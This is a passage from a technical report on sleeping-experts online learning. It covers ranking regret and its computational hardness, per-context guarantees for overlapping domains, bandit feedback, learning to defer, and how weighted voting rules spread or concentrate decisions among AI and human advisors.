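The targets in the proof for SBayes spread weight over several specialists. Such a mixture can also be used as a policy that picks one of the awake specialists at random, with probabilities proportional to their target weights. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a ranking is a limiting case of such a mixture. The first specialist gets a weight of 1, the second ε, the third ε² and so on, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With ε = 0.01, the mixture follows the highest-ranked awake specialist at least 99 per cent of the time, and this share approaches 100 per cent as ε approaches zero.

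The 1997 bound of Freund and colleagues becomes weak in this limit because it multiplies each advisor's loss difference by that advisor's target weight. A round in which the top advisor sleeps and the second leads counts about a hundredth as much as one in which the top advisor is awake, and a round led by the third counts about a ten-thousandth as much. With 1,000 advisors, the weighted sum of loss differences cannot exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The aggregator could therefore lose about 700 more than the ranking in rounds led by the second advisor, or about 70,000 more in rounds led by the third, without violating the bound. As ε approaches zero, the bound covers only the rounds in which the top advisor is awake.

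A larger ε would count the rounds more evenly, but the mixture would no longer behave like a ranking. When only the top two advisors are awake, a mixture with ε = 0.5 follows the top one just two thirds of the time. *Dying Experts* (2019) raises the same problem.

### Learning the best of N! rankings

With unlimited computing time, low ranking regret is easy to guarantee. Kleinberg and colleagues treat each ranking as an advisor who is always awake, and run the multiplicative weights update on all of them. Ten advisors have 10!, or about 3.6 million, rankings. The bound from the first section, √(2T ln d), limits the expected regret over 10,000 rounds to about 550, compared with about 215 against the best of ten single advisors. With 20 advisors, the limit rises only to about 920, but the algorithm must update 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings in every round.

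The regret cannot be much lower. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an opponent who wakes two advisors at a time, in a pattern like a sorting algorithm's, and assigns them random rewards. This takes about N log N contests, and each adds some regret. The open question was whether an efficient algorithm exists, meaning one whose computing time per round grows no faster than some fixed power of N.

They could rule this out only for algorithms that draw a ranking before looking at who is awake. Their proof uses the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is to take a list of demands that one item precede another and find the order that violates the fewest. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient way to solve it would also give efficient ways to solve thousands of other problems, and computer scientists believe none exist. In each round of the proof, the two advisors named in a randomly chosen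 demand are awake, and the one who should come first gets a reward. An algorithm that looks at who is awake can do well in this setup by learning separately for each pair which advisor to pick.

Kanade and Steinke (2012), in *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, removed the restriction. They showed that an efficient algorithm with low ranking regret, for arbitrary payoffs and patterns of waking, would also solve the problem of learning DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas. A DNF formula joins conditions into groups with "and", then joins the groups with "or", as in "(fever and rash) or (cough and not vaccinated)". Learning such formulas means finding, from randomly drawn examples, a rule that is very likely to be nearly always right on new ones. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1984, and the fastest method that Kanade and Steinke cite takes time that grows faster than any fixed power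 of the number of conditions.

Their construction starts from simpler rules that use only "or", such as "fever or not vaccinated". Each yes-or-no feature of a patient, such as a symptom, has two advisors that always answer "yes", one awake when the feature is present and the other when it is absent. A further advisor is always awake and always answers "no". If a ranking puts the advisors for "fever" and "not vaccinated" above the one that answers "no", and all the others below it, the ranking gives "yes" exactly when the patient has a fever or is unvaccinated.

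Every "or" rule corresponds in this way to a ranking that makes the same mistakes. An aggregator with low ranking regret would therefore predict almost as well as the best "or" rule, even on data that no such rule fits perfectly. Earlier results show how to turn a method that does this into one that learns DNF formulas.

The conclusion is conditional, since someone might still find an efficient way to learn DNF formulas. Gaillard and colleagues call the general ranking problem NP-hard, but neither proof establishes NP-hardness. The result also doesn't apply to Freund and colleagues' benchmark, for which SBayes is efficient.

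Kale and colleagues extended the hardness result to decisions made up of parts, such as a route made up of road segments that may be closed. The number of routes can be exponential in the number of segments, and here even achieving low per-advisor regret, with each route as an advisor, is as hard as learning DNF formulas. Their proof represents each "or" rule by a group of routes, exactly one of which is open in each round. A ranking with that group at the top makes the same mistakes as the rule, so the proof also covers ranking regret. This step relies on exactly one route in the group being open, so it does not give a general way to convert between the two benchmarks.

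### Cases with efficient algorithms

Kale and colleagues also show that the problem stays hard without a hostile opponent, even when each round is an independent random draw, if the losses can depend on which advisors are awake. The efficient algorithms avoid this difficulty mainly by assuming that losses are independent of availability.

Follow-the-awake-leader is efficient because it assumes that each advisor's average payoff is fixed. This assumption can suit specialists who abstain outside their field, if each is about equally reliable on everything they answer. For decisions that combine several options, *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Thompson Sampling in Sleeping Semi-Bandits* (2026) studies another method for random payoffs, Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each option and acts as if those averages were true. The paper's guarantees hold even when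 an opponent decides which options are available, whereas earlier guarantees for this method required availability to be random.

In the opposite case, losses are arbitrary but advisors' availability is random. Neu and Valko (2014), in *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses*, build on earlier work by Varun Kanade, Brendan McMahan and Brent Bryan. Their aggregator adds random noise to each advisor's total loss and follows the awake advisor with the lowest result. A sleeping advisor's loss is usually unknown, so the aggregator uses that advisor's last observed loss instead. If an advisor is awake one round in five, each observed loss is therefore counted about five times, which gives the right total on average.

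For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, their bound is about 1,625, or 727 if every advisor is awake at least half the time. Under bandit feedback, their regret grew with T^(2/3). Later work reduced this to about √T, and *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (van Erven, Mayo and Olkhovskaya, 2025) reached the same rate for decisions made up of parts.

Random availability is a reasonable model of a physician on leave or an AI system down for maintenance. It does not fit a specialist that is available because the question is in its field, since the question also affects how well the other advisors would answer.

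*Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player can use only a random subset of moves in each round. A full strategy could need a separate plan for every subset, but the paper proves that one weight per move is enough to match that strategy's overall frequencies of play as closely as desired. The player rescales the weights of the available moves to add up to 1, just as SBayes does with awake specialists.

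In one of their examples, a player of rock-paper-scissors has all three moves half the time and only paper and scissors otherwise. Weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 on rock, paper and scissors give overall frequencies of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their learning algorithm keeps ranking regret low and, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The result requires each player's available moves to be independent of the other's. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends it to games with several moves in sequence, where availability must also be independent from one decision to the next. Without independence, even an approximate equilibrium might have no compact description. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*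 (2026) studies a different model, with random payoffs, and partly relaxes a similar independence assumption by letting the available options depend on those in the previous round.

Restrictions on who can be awake also help. Kanade and Steinke note that if only a few advisors are ever awake at once, the aggregator can learn separately for each possible set. With 20 advisors and at most three awake, there are 1,350 sets. *Dying Experts* gives efficient algorithms for advisors who never return once they fall asleep, such as AI models that their developers permanently withdraw.

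### Settling for a multiple of the best ranking's loss

*Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) keeps the worst-case setting but relaxes the goal, allowing the aggregator's loss to be up to α times the best ranking's loss, plus a term that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For advisors who are either right or wrong, it gives an efficient algorithm where α equals the number of advisors, N, and the extra term is about N², even under bandit feedback. This guarantee is weak, because with ten advisors and a best ranking that errs 5 per cent of the time, it allows the aggregator to err half the time.

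The factor is much smaller if exactly one awake advisor is right in each round, as when every advisor bets on a different horse. The algorithm then runs a knockout tournament among the awake advisors. For each pair, a separate learner picks the winner based on the pair's past results. With 16 advisors awake, the tournament has four stages. If the final winner is wrong, the correct advisor has lost a match, so the learner for that match made a mistake. The best ranking gets all the correct advisor's matches right in rounds where it picks that advisor, and at most four wrong in other rounds. This makes α proportional to log K, where K is the largest number of advisors awake at once.

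If two advisors are right in each round, the factor rises to the order of K². Even if only one is right, matching the best ranking without any such factor is as hard as learning DNF formulas.

### What hardness implies about rankings

The hardness results are about how hard it is to find the best ranking, not how good that ranking is. The medical and legal advisors who answer everything can be ranked in only two ways. An aggregator can easily learn which ranking is better, but following either one leads to errors half the time. In a large panel, the best ranking might be excellent but infeasible to find.

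The results also concern how computing time grows with panel size. Eight advisors can be ranked in 40,320 ways, and an ordinary computer can update a weight for each ranking after every question. An institution that chooses among a handful of AI models and human experts can therefore try every ranking.

For large panels, the obstacle is computation, not data. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) achieves nearly the best possible regret against any finite set of policies when contexts are random, given a subroutine that calculates how well the best policy would have done on past data. This result covers rankings if the context is the list of awake advisors. But for rankings the subroutine would have to solve minimum feedback arc set, so the problem is still computationally hard.

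The efficiency of SBayes does not make per-advisor regret the better goal either. Low per-advisor regret is easier to achieve partly because it is a weaker requirement, as shown by the aggregator that followed the worst of three advisors for 500 rounds. For a small panel, the case for a single ranking depends on whether the advisors keep the same order of competence wherever they answer the same questions. An institution can check this from their records.

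## Guarantees for every context, and what they cost

If the advisors' order of competence changes from one domain to another, an aggregator needs a separate guarantee for each domain. Per-context regret measures this. For a context c, it is

per-context regret = Σ ℓₜ − min over i of Σ ℓₜ(i), with both sums over the rounds in c

As before, ℓₜ is the aggregator's loss in round t and ℓₜ(i) is the loss of advisor i. If contexts don't overlap, the aggregator can keep all these regrets low by running a separate copy of an ordinary algorithm, such as multiplicative weights, in each context. But contexts often overlap. A question about a child's dose belongs to medicine, paediatrics and pharmacology, and the aggregator's single answer counts toward its regret in all three.

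### Pairs of advisors and contexts

*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, by Avrim Blum and Thodoris Lykouris, uses the solution sketched in the first section. Every advisor gets a copy for every context, and each copy, called an advisor-context pair, is awake only in its own context. The regret against the pair (B, medicine) is the aggregator's loss minus B's loss over the medical questions. An aggregator with low regret against every pair therefore has low regret in every context.

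With ten advisors and 100 contexts, there are 1,000 specialists, one for each advisor-context pair, plus ten that are awake for every question, one for each advisor. Blum and Lykouris use an algorithm whose regret against each specialist depends on the number of rounds in which that specialist is awake. With N specialists in all, regret is at most on the order of √(n ln N) in a context with n questions and √(T ln N) over all T questions.

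On a question about a hospital's liability, the medical and legal copies of every advisor are awake. If the aggregator follows C on such questions and this makes it do worse than B over medicine as a whole, the weight of B's medical copy grows, and the aggregator follows B more often on the shared questions. The guarantees for the two contexts cannot conflict, because a mistake on a shared question counts the same in both, so the advisor that makes fewer mistakes on those questions is the better choice for both.

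This depends on how mistakes are counted in each context. Blum and Lykouris prove that the goal can be impossible if each group's error is instead measured as the average of its false positive and false negative rates. An invented example shows why. Two groups of loan applicants share 100 people who look alike, half of whom would repay. The first group also contains 900 people who clearly would repay, and the second contains 900 who clearly would not.

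If the lender refuses the shared applicants, it wrongly refuses 50 of the first group's 950 good borrowers and accepts no bad ones, so the average of the two rates is 2.6 per cent. In the second group, it refuses all 50 good borrowers, and the average is 50 per cent. Accepting the shared applicants reverses the two figures, and deciding by coin toss gives both groups about 26 per cent. Each group has a rule that achieves 2.6 per cent, but no rule comes close to that in both groups. If the measure were the number of errors, either decision would give each group 50.

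Low per-context regret also gives each group a reason to stay in the shared system, since it could gain little by leaving and using its advisors separately. But Blum and Lykouris show that a group can gain by withholding an advisor under standard sleeping-experts algorithms, including AdaNormalHedge, which they otherwise recommend. Running a separate algorithm for every combination of groups removes this incentive, but 100 groups can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

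### Learning from a fixed sample

The aggregator described so far learns from each case as it arrives. Many institutions instead have a fixed set of past cases and want one rule for future ones. Tosh and Hsu (2021) extend the guarantees to this setting in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. One of their motivating examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images. It can have high overall accuracy even if its errors are concentrated on a rare and aggressive type of cancer.

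Multi-group learning, which Tosh and Hsu credit to Rothblum and Yona, is the problem of finding one rule that satisfies, for every group g on a list,

error of the rule on g ≤ lowest error of any advisor on g + a small excess

The sample and the future cases have to be independent draws from the same population. Tosh and Hsu then build the rule in four steps:

1. They form all advisor-context pairs and run a sleeping-experts algorithm through half of the sample, one case at a time.
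2. Before each case, they save the current weights, so a sample of 10,000 cases yields 5,000 saved sets of weights.
3. For a new case, they pick one of the saved sets at random.
4. They draw one of the awake pairs in proportion to its weight in that set, and follow that pair's advisor.

The algorithm fixed each set of weights before the next case arrived, so the loss on that case is a fair estimate of how those weights would do on new cases. In every context, the average of these losses over the run is close to the best advisor's, because the regret is low. The excess error in a context with n cases is therefore about the regret divided by n, plus a margin for chance. Both terms are at most of the order of √(ln N / n), where N is now the number of pairs.

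Tosh and Hsu use the other half of the sample to estimate how common each context is, which they need to set the learning rates. Sun and colleagues avoid the split by using an algorithm that adjusts the rates as it runs.

The resulting rule is hard to inspect because it consists of thousands of sets of weights and a random draw. Tosh and Hsu also give a simpler method that produces a list such as "if the question is legal, follow C; otherwise, if it is medical, follow B; otherwise follow A". It starts with the best advisor overall. It then looks for a context where some advisor beats the current list by more than a set tolerance, adds that context and advisor to the front of the list, and repeats until it finds no more. Each addition lowers the overall error, so the method eventually stops.

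The list has a weaker guarantee. With 10 advisors, 100 contexts and 10,000 cases in a context, the better of the paper's two limits for the list is about ten times the limit for the random rule, ignoring constants.

If contexts don't overlap, such a list can be written directly from a table of each advisor's score in each context. Tosh and Hsu prove that the table may not be enough when contexts overlap, because it omits how many questions they share and how the advisors do on those questions. They construct two situations with the same two contexts, context sizes and scores. For any list, there is a context in one of the two situations where the list does at least 12.5 percentage points worse than the best advisor.

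### What many or rare contexts cost

With 10 advisors and 100 contexts, the error scale is √(ln 1,000 / n), leaving out constants, where n is the number of questions in a context. It is about 0.03 after 10,000 questions but 0.26 after 100. At 0.26, the aggregator could make about 26 more mistakes in those 100 questions than the best advisor in that context and still meet the guarantee.

In the invented panel, B errs on 5 per cent of medical questions and A, the best advisor overall, errs on 15 per cent. If the panel had ten advisors and medicine were one of 100 contexts, the guaranteed limit on the aggregator's error rate in medicine would fall below A's 15 per cent only after about 700 medical questions. Until then, the guarantee does not rule out the aggregator doing worse than an institution that always follows A.

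The number of contexts affects the error much less than the number of questions in each one. If an institution divides a million questions evenly among 100 contexts, each has 10,000 questions and an error scale of 0.03. If it divides them among 10,000 contexts, each has only 100 questions, and the scale rises to 0.34. Most of that increase comes from having fewer questions per context, because even 100 contexts with 100 questions each would have a scale of 0.26.

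An institution can therefore list broad and narrow contexts together without weakening the guarantees much. Adding 900 narrow contexts to the original 100 raises the scale for a context with 10,000 questions from 0.026 to 0.030. Each narrow context has only a weak guarantee until it receives enough questions.

The constants matter to an institution that wants to rely on the guarantee. Tosh and Hsu's proven limit has a leading factor of 60. With 10 advisors, 100 contexts and 95 per cent confidence, the limit exceeds 1 in any context with fewer than about 75,000 cases, so it guarantees nothing there. Proven constants are usually pessimistic, so real performance may be far better, but the theory does not establish by how much.

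Sun and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a worst-case excess error that grows with the number of contexts. In their example, every question has many yes-or-no features, and each feature defines two contexts, one for "yes" and one for "no". Only one feature is related to the answer. With enough features, some irrelevant ones will seem related by chance, and the aggregator cannot distinguish them from the relevant one. For any method, there is a version of this example in which some context has an excess error of at least the order of √(ln G / n), where G is the number of contexts.

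### Why not learn each combination separately

An obvious alternative is to divide the questions into cells. Each cell contains all the questions that belong to exactly the same contexts, such as those that are medical and legal but nothing else. Cells never overlap, so an institution could choose the advisor with the best past record in each cell.

Sun and colleagues show why this fails when there are many contexts. They take G cells of equal size and define G contexts, each containing all the cells except one. One of two advisors is slightly better in every cell. Each context contains almost all the data, so an aggregator that pools data within contexts can find the better advisor. A method that treats each cell separately has only 1/G of the data for each choice, so it picks the wrong advisor in many cells.

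Its excess error is of the order of √(G/n), compared with √(ln(2G)/n) for the method based on advisor-context pairs. With 100 contexts and 10,000 questions, these are about 0.1 and 0.02. The comparison would change if a different advisor were best in each cell, because a benchmark that follows one advisor throughout a context would then be less accurate than one that chooses an advisor for each cell.

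### When the error falls faster

The faster 1/n rate that second-order bounds make possible depends on a condition that Sun and colleagues set for each context. Let d be the aggregator's loss minus the loss of the context's best advisor, on a random question from the context. For some constant γ and every possible set of weights on the pairs, the condition is

average of d² ≤ γ × average of d

This excludes cases in which the aggregator often performs differently from the best advisor but does almost as well on average. Such cases are hard to learn from because the frequent differences add a lot of noise, and the small gap in average performance gives little evidence of which is better.

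If the best advisor in the context is perfect, d always lies between 0 and 1, so d² ≤ d and γ is 1. If the best advisor beats every other advisor by at least δ in every cell of the context, γ is 1/δ. For yes-or-no questions, it is also enough that one advisor always gives the likelier answer and that the probability of this answer being right is never close to 50 per cent. If that probability is always at least 90 per cent, γ is 1.25.

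The excess error is then of the order of γ ln N / n. For 1,000 pairs, leaving out constants:

| Questions in the context | No condition | Best advisor ahead by 10 points in every cell | Perfect advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |

In a context with 100 questions, a lead of ten percentage points makes no difference, because the general limit of 0.26 is smaller than the limit from the faster rate. The lead starts to help at about 700 questions, so the faster rate mostly benefits contexts that are already common, unless one advisor is nearly perfect.

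Tosh and Hsu had already reached the 1/n rate with a simple vote for contexts with a perfect advisor. For each context, they choose an advisor who made no mistakes there in the sample, and the advisors chosen for a question's contexts vote on the answer. Without perfect advisors, the vote can perform badly. In one of their examples, with two advisors and three contexts, every such vote is more than 25 percentage points worse than the best advisor in at least one context.

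The lead has to hold in every cell because contexts share questions. Sun and colleagues prove this with an example in which one advisor always answers "no" and another always answers "yes". The questions could be purely medical, where the right answer is always "no"; purely legal, where it is always "yes"; or both medical and legal. Half of all questions are both, and for these the right answer is "yes" either slightly more or slightly less than half the time.

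In medicine, the "no" advisor errs about a third of the time and the "yes" advisor about two thirds. In law, the rates are reversed. Each context has a clear leader, but the aggregator still has to learn which answer is likelier on the shared questions. If it answers "no" when "yes" is likelier, it does worse in law than the "yes" advisor. The opposite mistake makes it do worse in medicine than the "no" advisor. It takes thousands of tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 49 per cent of the time, so no method can avoid an excess error of the order of 1/√n in one of the two contexts.

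### When the aggregator sees only some outcomes

All of these guarantees assume that the aggregator eventually learns how every awake advisor did on every question. But a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid. Blum and Lykouris study this one-sided feedback through a slightly harder problem, in which the aggregator learns the outcome of a question only if it accepts a loss of 1. A lender can apply the same methods by granting a loan whenever they call for learning the outcome.

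Even with a single context, one-sided feedback slows learning under this approach. Suppose the aggregator pays on E randomly chosen questions out of T and loses up to E on them. Its regret over those questions is on the order of √E, which scales up to T/√E over all T questions. The total, E + T/√E, is lowest when E is about T^(2/3), and the regret is then also on the order of T^(2/3). For 10,000 questions that is about 460, compared with 100 when the aggregator sees every outcome.

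With many contexts, the aggregator also has to decide where to use its tests. Blum and Lykouris give three methods. The last two columns of the table show their limits per question, with constants and logarithms left out, for a context with 1,000 questions out of a million. G is the number of contexts.

| How the aggregator chooses its tests | Regret in a context | With 2 contexts | With 10 contexts |
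|---|---|---|---|
| Separately in each cell | 2^(G/3) × n^(2/3) | 0.16 | none |
| At a steady rate over all questions | T^(1/6) × n^(1/2) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| At a rate that adapts to the contexts' sizes | G × n^(3/4) | 0.36 | none |

The best one could hope for here is n^(2/3), or 0.1 per question. Testing separately in each cell achieves this rate but becomes useless with more than a few contexts. Testing at a steady rate works for any number of contexts but rarely tests the small ones. The adaptive method avoids both problems, but its limit falls so slowly that with 100 contexts it guarantees nothing until a context has had 100 million questions. Blum and Lykouris leave open whether one method can combine the advantages.

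Under full bandit feedback, a hospital sees how a patient responds to the treatment it gave but not how they would have responded to another. Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, handle this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of choosing that option, which gives the right total on average. With K options, at most A of them awake at once, the regret against each option over T rounds is at most on the order of √(TA ln K). The best earlier bound was K times as large.

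The method extends to options recommended by M sleeping advisors, with regret of the order of √(TK ln M) against each one. To apply this to contexts, an aggregator can treat "follow B" as an option and the pair (B, medicine) as a sleeping advisor that recommends this option on every medical question. With 10 advisors, 1,000 pairs and a million questions, the regret bound is about 8,300 for every pair. That is less than 0.01 per question for an advisor who is always awake, but 0.83 per question in a context with 10,000 questions. In a context with fewer than 8,300 questions, the bound guarantees nothing.

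Giving each pair its own learning rate removes this weakness when the aggregator sees every loss, but not under bandit feedback. Nguyen and Mehta prove that any algorithm with the best possible limit on overall regret under bandit feedback has some option whose regret can grow in proportion to its own awake rounds. To keep its overall regret low, an aggregator must rarely try options that look bad, so it may miss the short periods when one of them is good.

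An aggregator can protect small contexts if it accepts a higher total limit. Suppose it runs a standard bandit algorithm separately in each of 100 contexts that do not overlap, with 10,000 questions each. The limit is about 480 per context, or 0.05 per question. But the limits add up to 48,000, so the aggregator's guarantee against the best single advisor overall is nearly six times weaker than the 8,300 above.

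### Deferring to a changing pool of experts

Learning to defer is the problem of deciding, for each question, whether a predictive model should answer it or pass it to another decision-maker, such as a clinician or a larger model. Most earlier methods assume a fixed pool of experts and train on a fixed set of examples. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* drops both assumptions and works under bandit feedback.

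In each round, the system receives a question and a list of available experts. It either answers or defers to one of the experts. If it answers, it loses 1 for a mistake and learns only whether it was right. If it defers, it learns whether that expert was right and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 that combines the expert's mistakes with a fee.

For example, suppose the fee is a quarter of the loss from a mistake. After rescaling to keep losses at most 1, a correct answer from an expert has a loss of 0.2 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time then has an average loss of 0.28, so the system should answer for itself whenever it is more than 72 per cent likely to be right.

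The system scores each possible answer and each expert with a weighted sum of the question's features plus a constant. It usually picks the available option with the highest score and occasionally tries one at random to keep learning. The ranking can change with every question, so trust can vary by domain without a list of contexts. Regret is how much worse the system does than the best fixed set of scoring weights.

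An opponent may choose the questions and which experts are available, and the experts' reliability may drift over time. But the correct answer must come from a fixed probability distribution given the question and the available experts. The proof also assumes that one set of scoring weights can fit every question as well as weights chosen for that question alone, as measured by the smoother loss function the system trains on. This is a strong requirement for a simple weighted sum, and real advisors may not meet it.

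Under these assumptions, regret grows at most in proportion to N^(3/2) × T^(2/3), where N is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts and T is the number of questions. With two possible diagnoses and ten experts, N^(3/2) is about 42. After a million questions, the limit on regret is 0.42 per question, leaving out constants and the sizes of the weights and features. If the scores also satisfy a concentration condition, the main term grows with √T instead, and the limit falls to about 0.04. In both cases, doubling N nearly triples the main term.

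The paper's experiments used synthetic and real-world data, with experts whose reliability was fixed in some cases and drifted in others. The paper reports that the system routed questions selectively as experts' availability and reliability changed. This supports the claim that the method can tell experts apart, but it doesn't show that the method performs well in every domain. The regret bound doesn't show this either, because it covers only the total regret over all questions. A system could meet the bound and still send most questions of a rare kind to the wrong expert.

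## When trust by domain spreads decisions and when it does not

Regret bounds limit an aggregator's mistakes, but they don't measure whose advice it follows. Suppose two advisors always give the same answers. An aggregator can follow the first every time, follow the second every time or alternate between them, and its regret will be the same. The effective number of advisors is 1 in the first two cases and 2 if it alternates. Working out how a trust rule affects influence therefore requires further assumptions about how the advisors' skills differ. The calculations below without a cited source are inferences from invented panels, not published results.

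### One panel under three rules

A physician, a lawyer and a meteorologist advise on yes-or-no questions, of which a third are medical, a third legal and a third about the weather. The physician is right on 91 per cent of the medical questions, and the lawyer and the meteorologist are each right on 90 per cent of the questions in their own field. Outside their own field, all three are right 70 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent.

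| Rule | Accuracy | Who decides | Effective number of advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the overall leader | 77% | The physician, always | 1 |
| Follow the leader in each domain | 90% | Each advisor, a third of the time | 3 |
| Simple majority | 87% | No single advisor | not defined |

The physician is right on 77.0 per cent of all questions, and each of the other two advisors on 76.7 per cent. The difference comes from a single percentage point in medicine. Because of that one point, an institution that follows the overall leader lets the physician decide questions of law and weather too, although it has a much better advisor for each.

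Under a simple majority rule, an advisor's vote decides the result only if the other two advisors disagree. On medical questions, the physician's vote decides the result 42 per cent of the time, and each of the other votes does so 34 per cent of the time. The majority rule therefore spreads influence within each domain as well as across domains, but it is about three percentage points less accurate than following the leader in each domain.

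A regret bound can restrict influence indirectly if one advisor is clearly ahead. Suppose an aggregator runs the multiplicative weights update separately in each domain and draws one advisor at random for each question. Every time it follows the lawyer or the meteorologist on a medical question, it adds 0.21 to its expected regret against the physician. Over 10,000 medical questions, the bound of √(2T ln d) for three advisors is about 148. The aggregator can therefore follow the other two at most 148/0.21, or about 700, times on average, which leaves the physician with at least 93 per cent of the decisions. If the physician's lead were 0.01 instead of 0.21, the aggregator could follow the other two up to 14,800 times, which is more than the number of questions, so the bound would not limit anyone's share.

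### When one vote should outweigh the others

Picking a leader and counting heads are both special cases of a weighted vote. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied how a group with a common goal but unequal abilities should decide in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the best rule as a theorem and refer to Nitzan and Paroush for it. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which an advisor who is right with probability p has the weight

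w = ln(p / (1 − p))

This weight is the logarithm of the odds that the advisor is right. An advisor who is right half the time has a weight of 0, one who is right 70 per cent of the time has 0.85, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time has 2.20.

The weights use logarithms because the odds of independent advisors multiply. On a medical question, the odds of being right are about 10.1 to 1 for the physician and 2.33 to 1 for each of the others. If the physician answers "yes" and the other two answer "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are 10.1 / (2.33 × 2.33), or about 1.9 to 1, so "yes" is still right in 65 per cent of such cases. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the aggregator can simply add up the weights on each side.

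In the panel of three, the leader in each domain has a weight of 2.20 or 2.31, and the other two have a combined weight of 1.69, so the leader's vote always wins. The most accurate rule therefore spreads decisions evenly across the three domains but lets one advisor decide every case within each.

This monopoly depends on how accurate the outsiders are and how many there are. A leader who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. If the two outsiders in a domain were each right more than 75 per cent of the time, their combined odds would be higher, and they could outvote the leader when they agreed. At 80 per cent each, a simple majority of the three advisors would be right about 93 per cent of the time. If a third outsider joined two who are right 70 per cent of the time, and was equally accurate, the three would have a combined weight of 2.54 and could overrule the leader when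 they all agreed. They would do so on about 6 per cent of questions, raising accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with three people who are right 55, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. The best rule is to let the third decide everything. If the first person improves to 65 per cent, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right about 72 per cent of the time. The third person's weight stays the same because it depends only on their own competence, but their power falls from complete control to one of three equal votes. In a group of five people who are right 90, 90, 60, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, the best rule lets the two strongest decide when they agree and the other three break ties. It is right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for either of the strongest alone and 87.7 per cent for a simple majority. *A General Theorem and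 Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* extends this work with a theorem on when the best rule is a simple majority, an "elitist expert rule" or something in between.

Log-odds weights settle at fixed values once the aggregator knows each advisor's accuracy, whereas the halving rule from online learning eventually gives nearly all the weight to whoever makes the fewest mistakes. Suppose five independent advisors answer the questions in a domain, one right 81 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent. Under the halving rule, the aggregator ends up being right 81 per cent of the time, although a simple majority of the five would be right 94 per cent of the time. Its regret is still low because regret is measured against the best single advisor. When several advisors in a domain are about equally good, minimizing regret in this way can therefore give one of them nearly all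 the influence, even though accuracy does not require it.

The case for pooling depends on advisors making independent errors. Suppose the leader in a domain is right 80 per cent of the time, and the other two advisors are copies of one AI model that is right 70 per cent of the time. The leader has a weight of 1.39, and the copies have a combined weight of 1.69. Since the copies always agree, they win every vote, and accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating correlated voters as a bloc with a single weight based on the bloc's accuracy. The two copies would then share a weight of 0.85, and the leader would decide again.

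An institution can do this only if it knows which errors tend to occur together, and there are some patterns that no weighted vote can fully exploit. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90 per cent of the time. Since one voter is always wrong, a unanimous verdict must be wrong. Simple majority is right 81 per cent of the time, while a rule that follows the majority when the vote is split but reverses unanimous verdicts is right 82 per cent of the time.

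### An advisor who is best everywhere

Suppose an AI model that is right 92 per cent of the time in every domain joins the physician, the lawyer and the meteorologist. Every decision then goes to the model, whether we follow the overall leader or the leader in each domain.

Log-odds voting would change this only slightly. In each domain the model has a weight of 2.44, more than any other advisor but less than the other three combined. Its answer then prevails unless all three oppose it, which happens on about 4 per cent of questions. Accuracy rises from 92 to about 95 per cent, so the human advisors are still worth keeping.

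The more general the advisors' competence is, the more likely it is that one of them leads in every domain. Suppose there are five advisors and four domains. If the advisors' strengths in different domains are independent, each has a (1/5)⁴ chance of leading in all four, so the chance that one of the five does is 5/625, or 1 in 125. With N advisors and D domains, the chance is 1/N^(D−1). If competence is purely general, the advisors rank in the same order in every domain, so one advisor always leads in all of them.

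In a simple model of the cases in between, each domain follows the general order of competence with probability g and otherwise has its own random order.

| g | Chance that one advisor leads in all four domains | Average share of decisions for the advisor with the most general competence | Effective number of advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 60% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 84% | 1.3 |
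| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The last column uses the average of the summed squared shares. Even with independent strengths, the effective number is 2.5 instead of 5, because four domains can have at most four leaders and one advisor often leads in two. At g = 0.5, a sweep is still unlikely, but one advisor makes most of the decisions on average, so the chance of a sweep understates the concentration. Adding domains makes a sweep rarer but leaves that advisor's average share at 60 per cent.

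Where AI models fall on this scale has to be measured, because no regret bound can determine it. The table also holds advisors' competence fixed, but in practice an aggregator's choices can change it.

### Advisors who improve only when consulted

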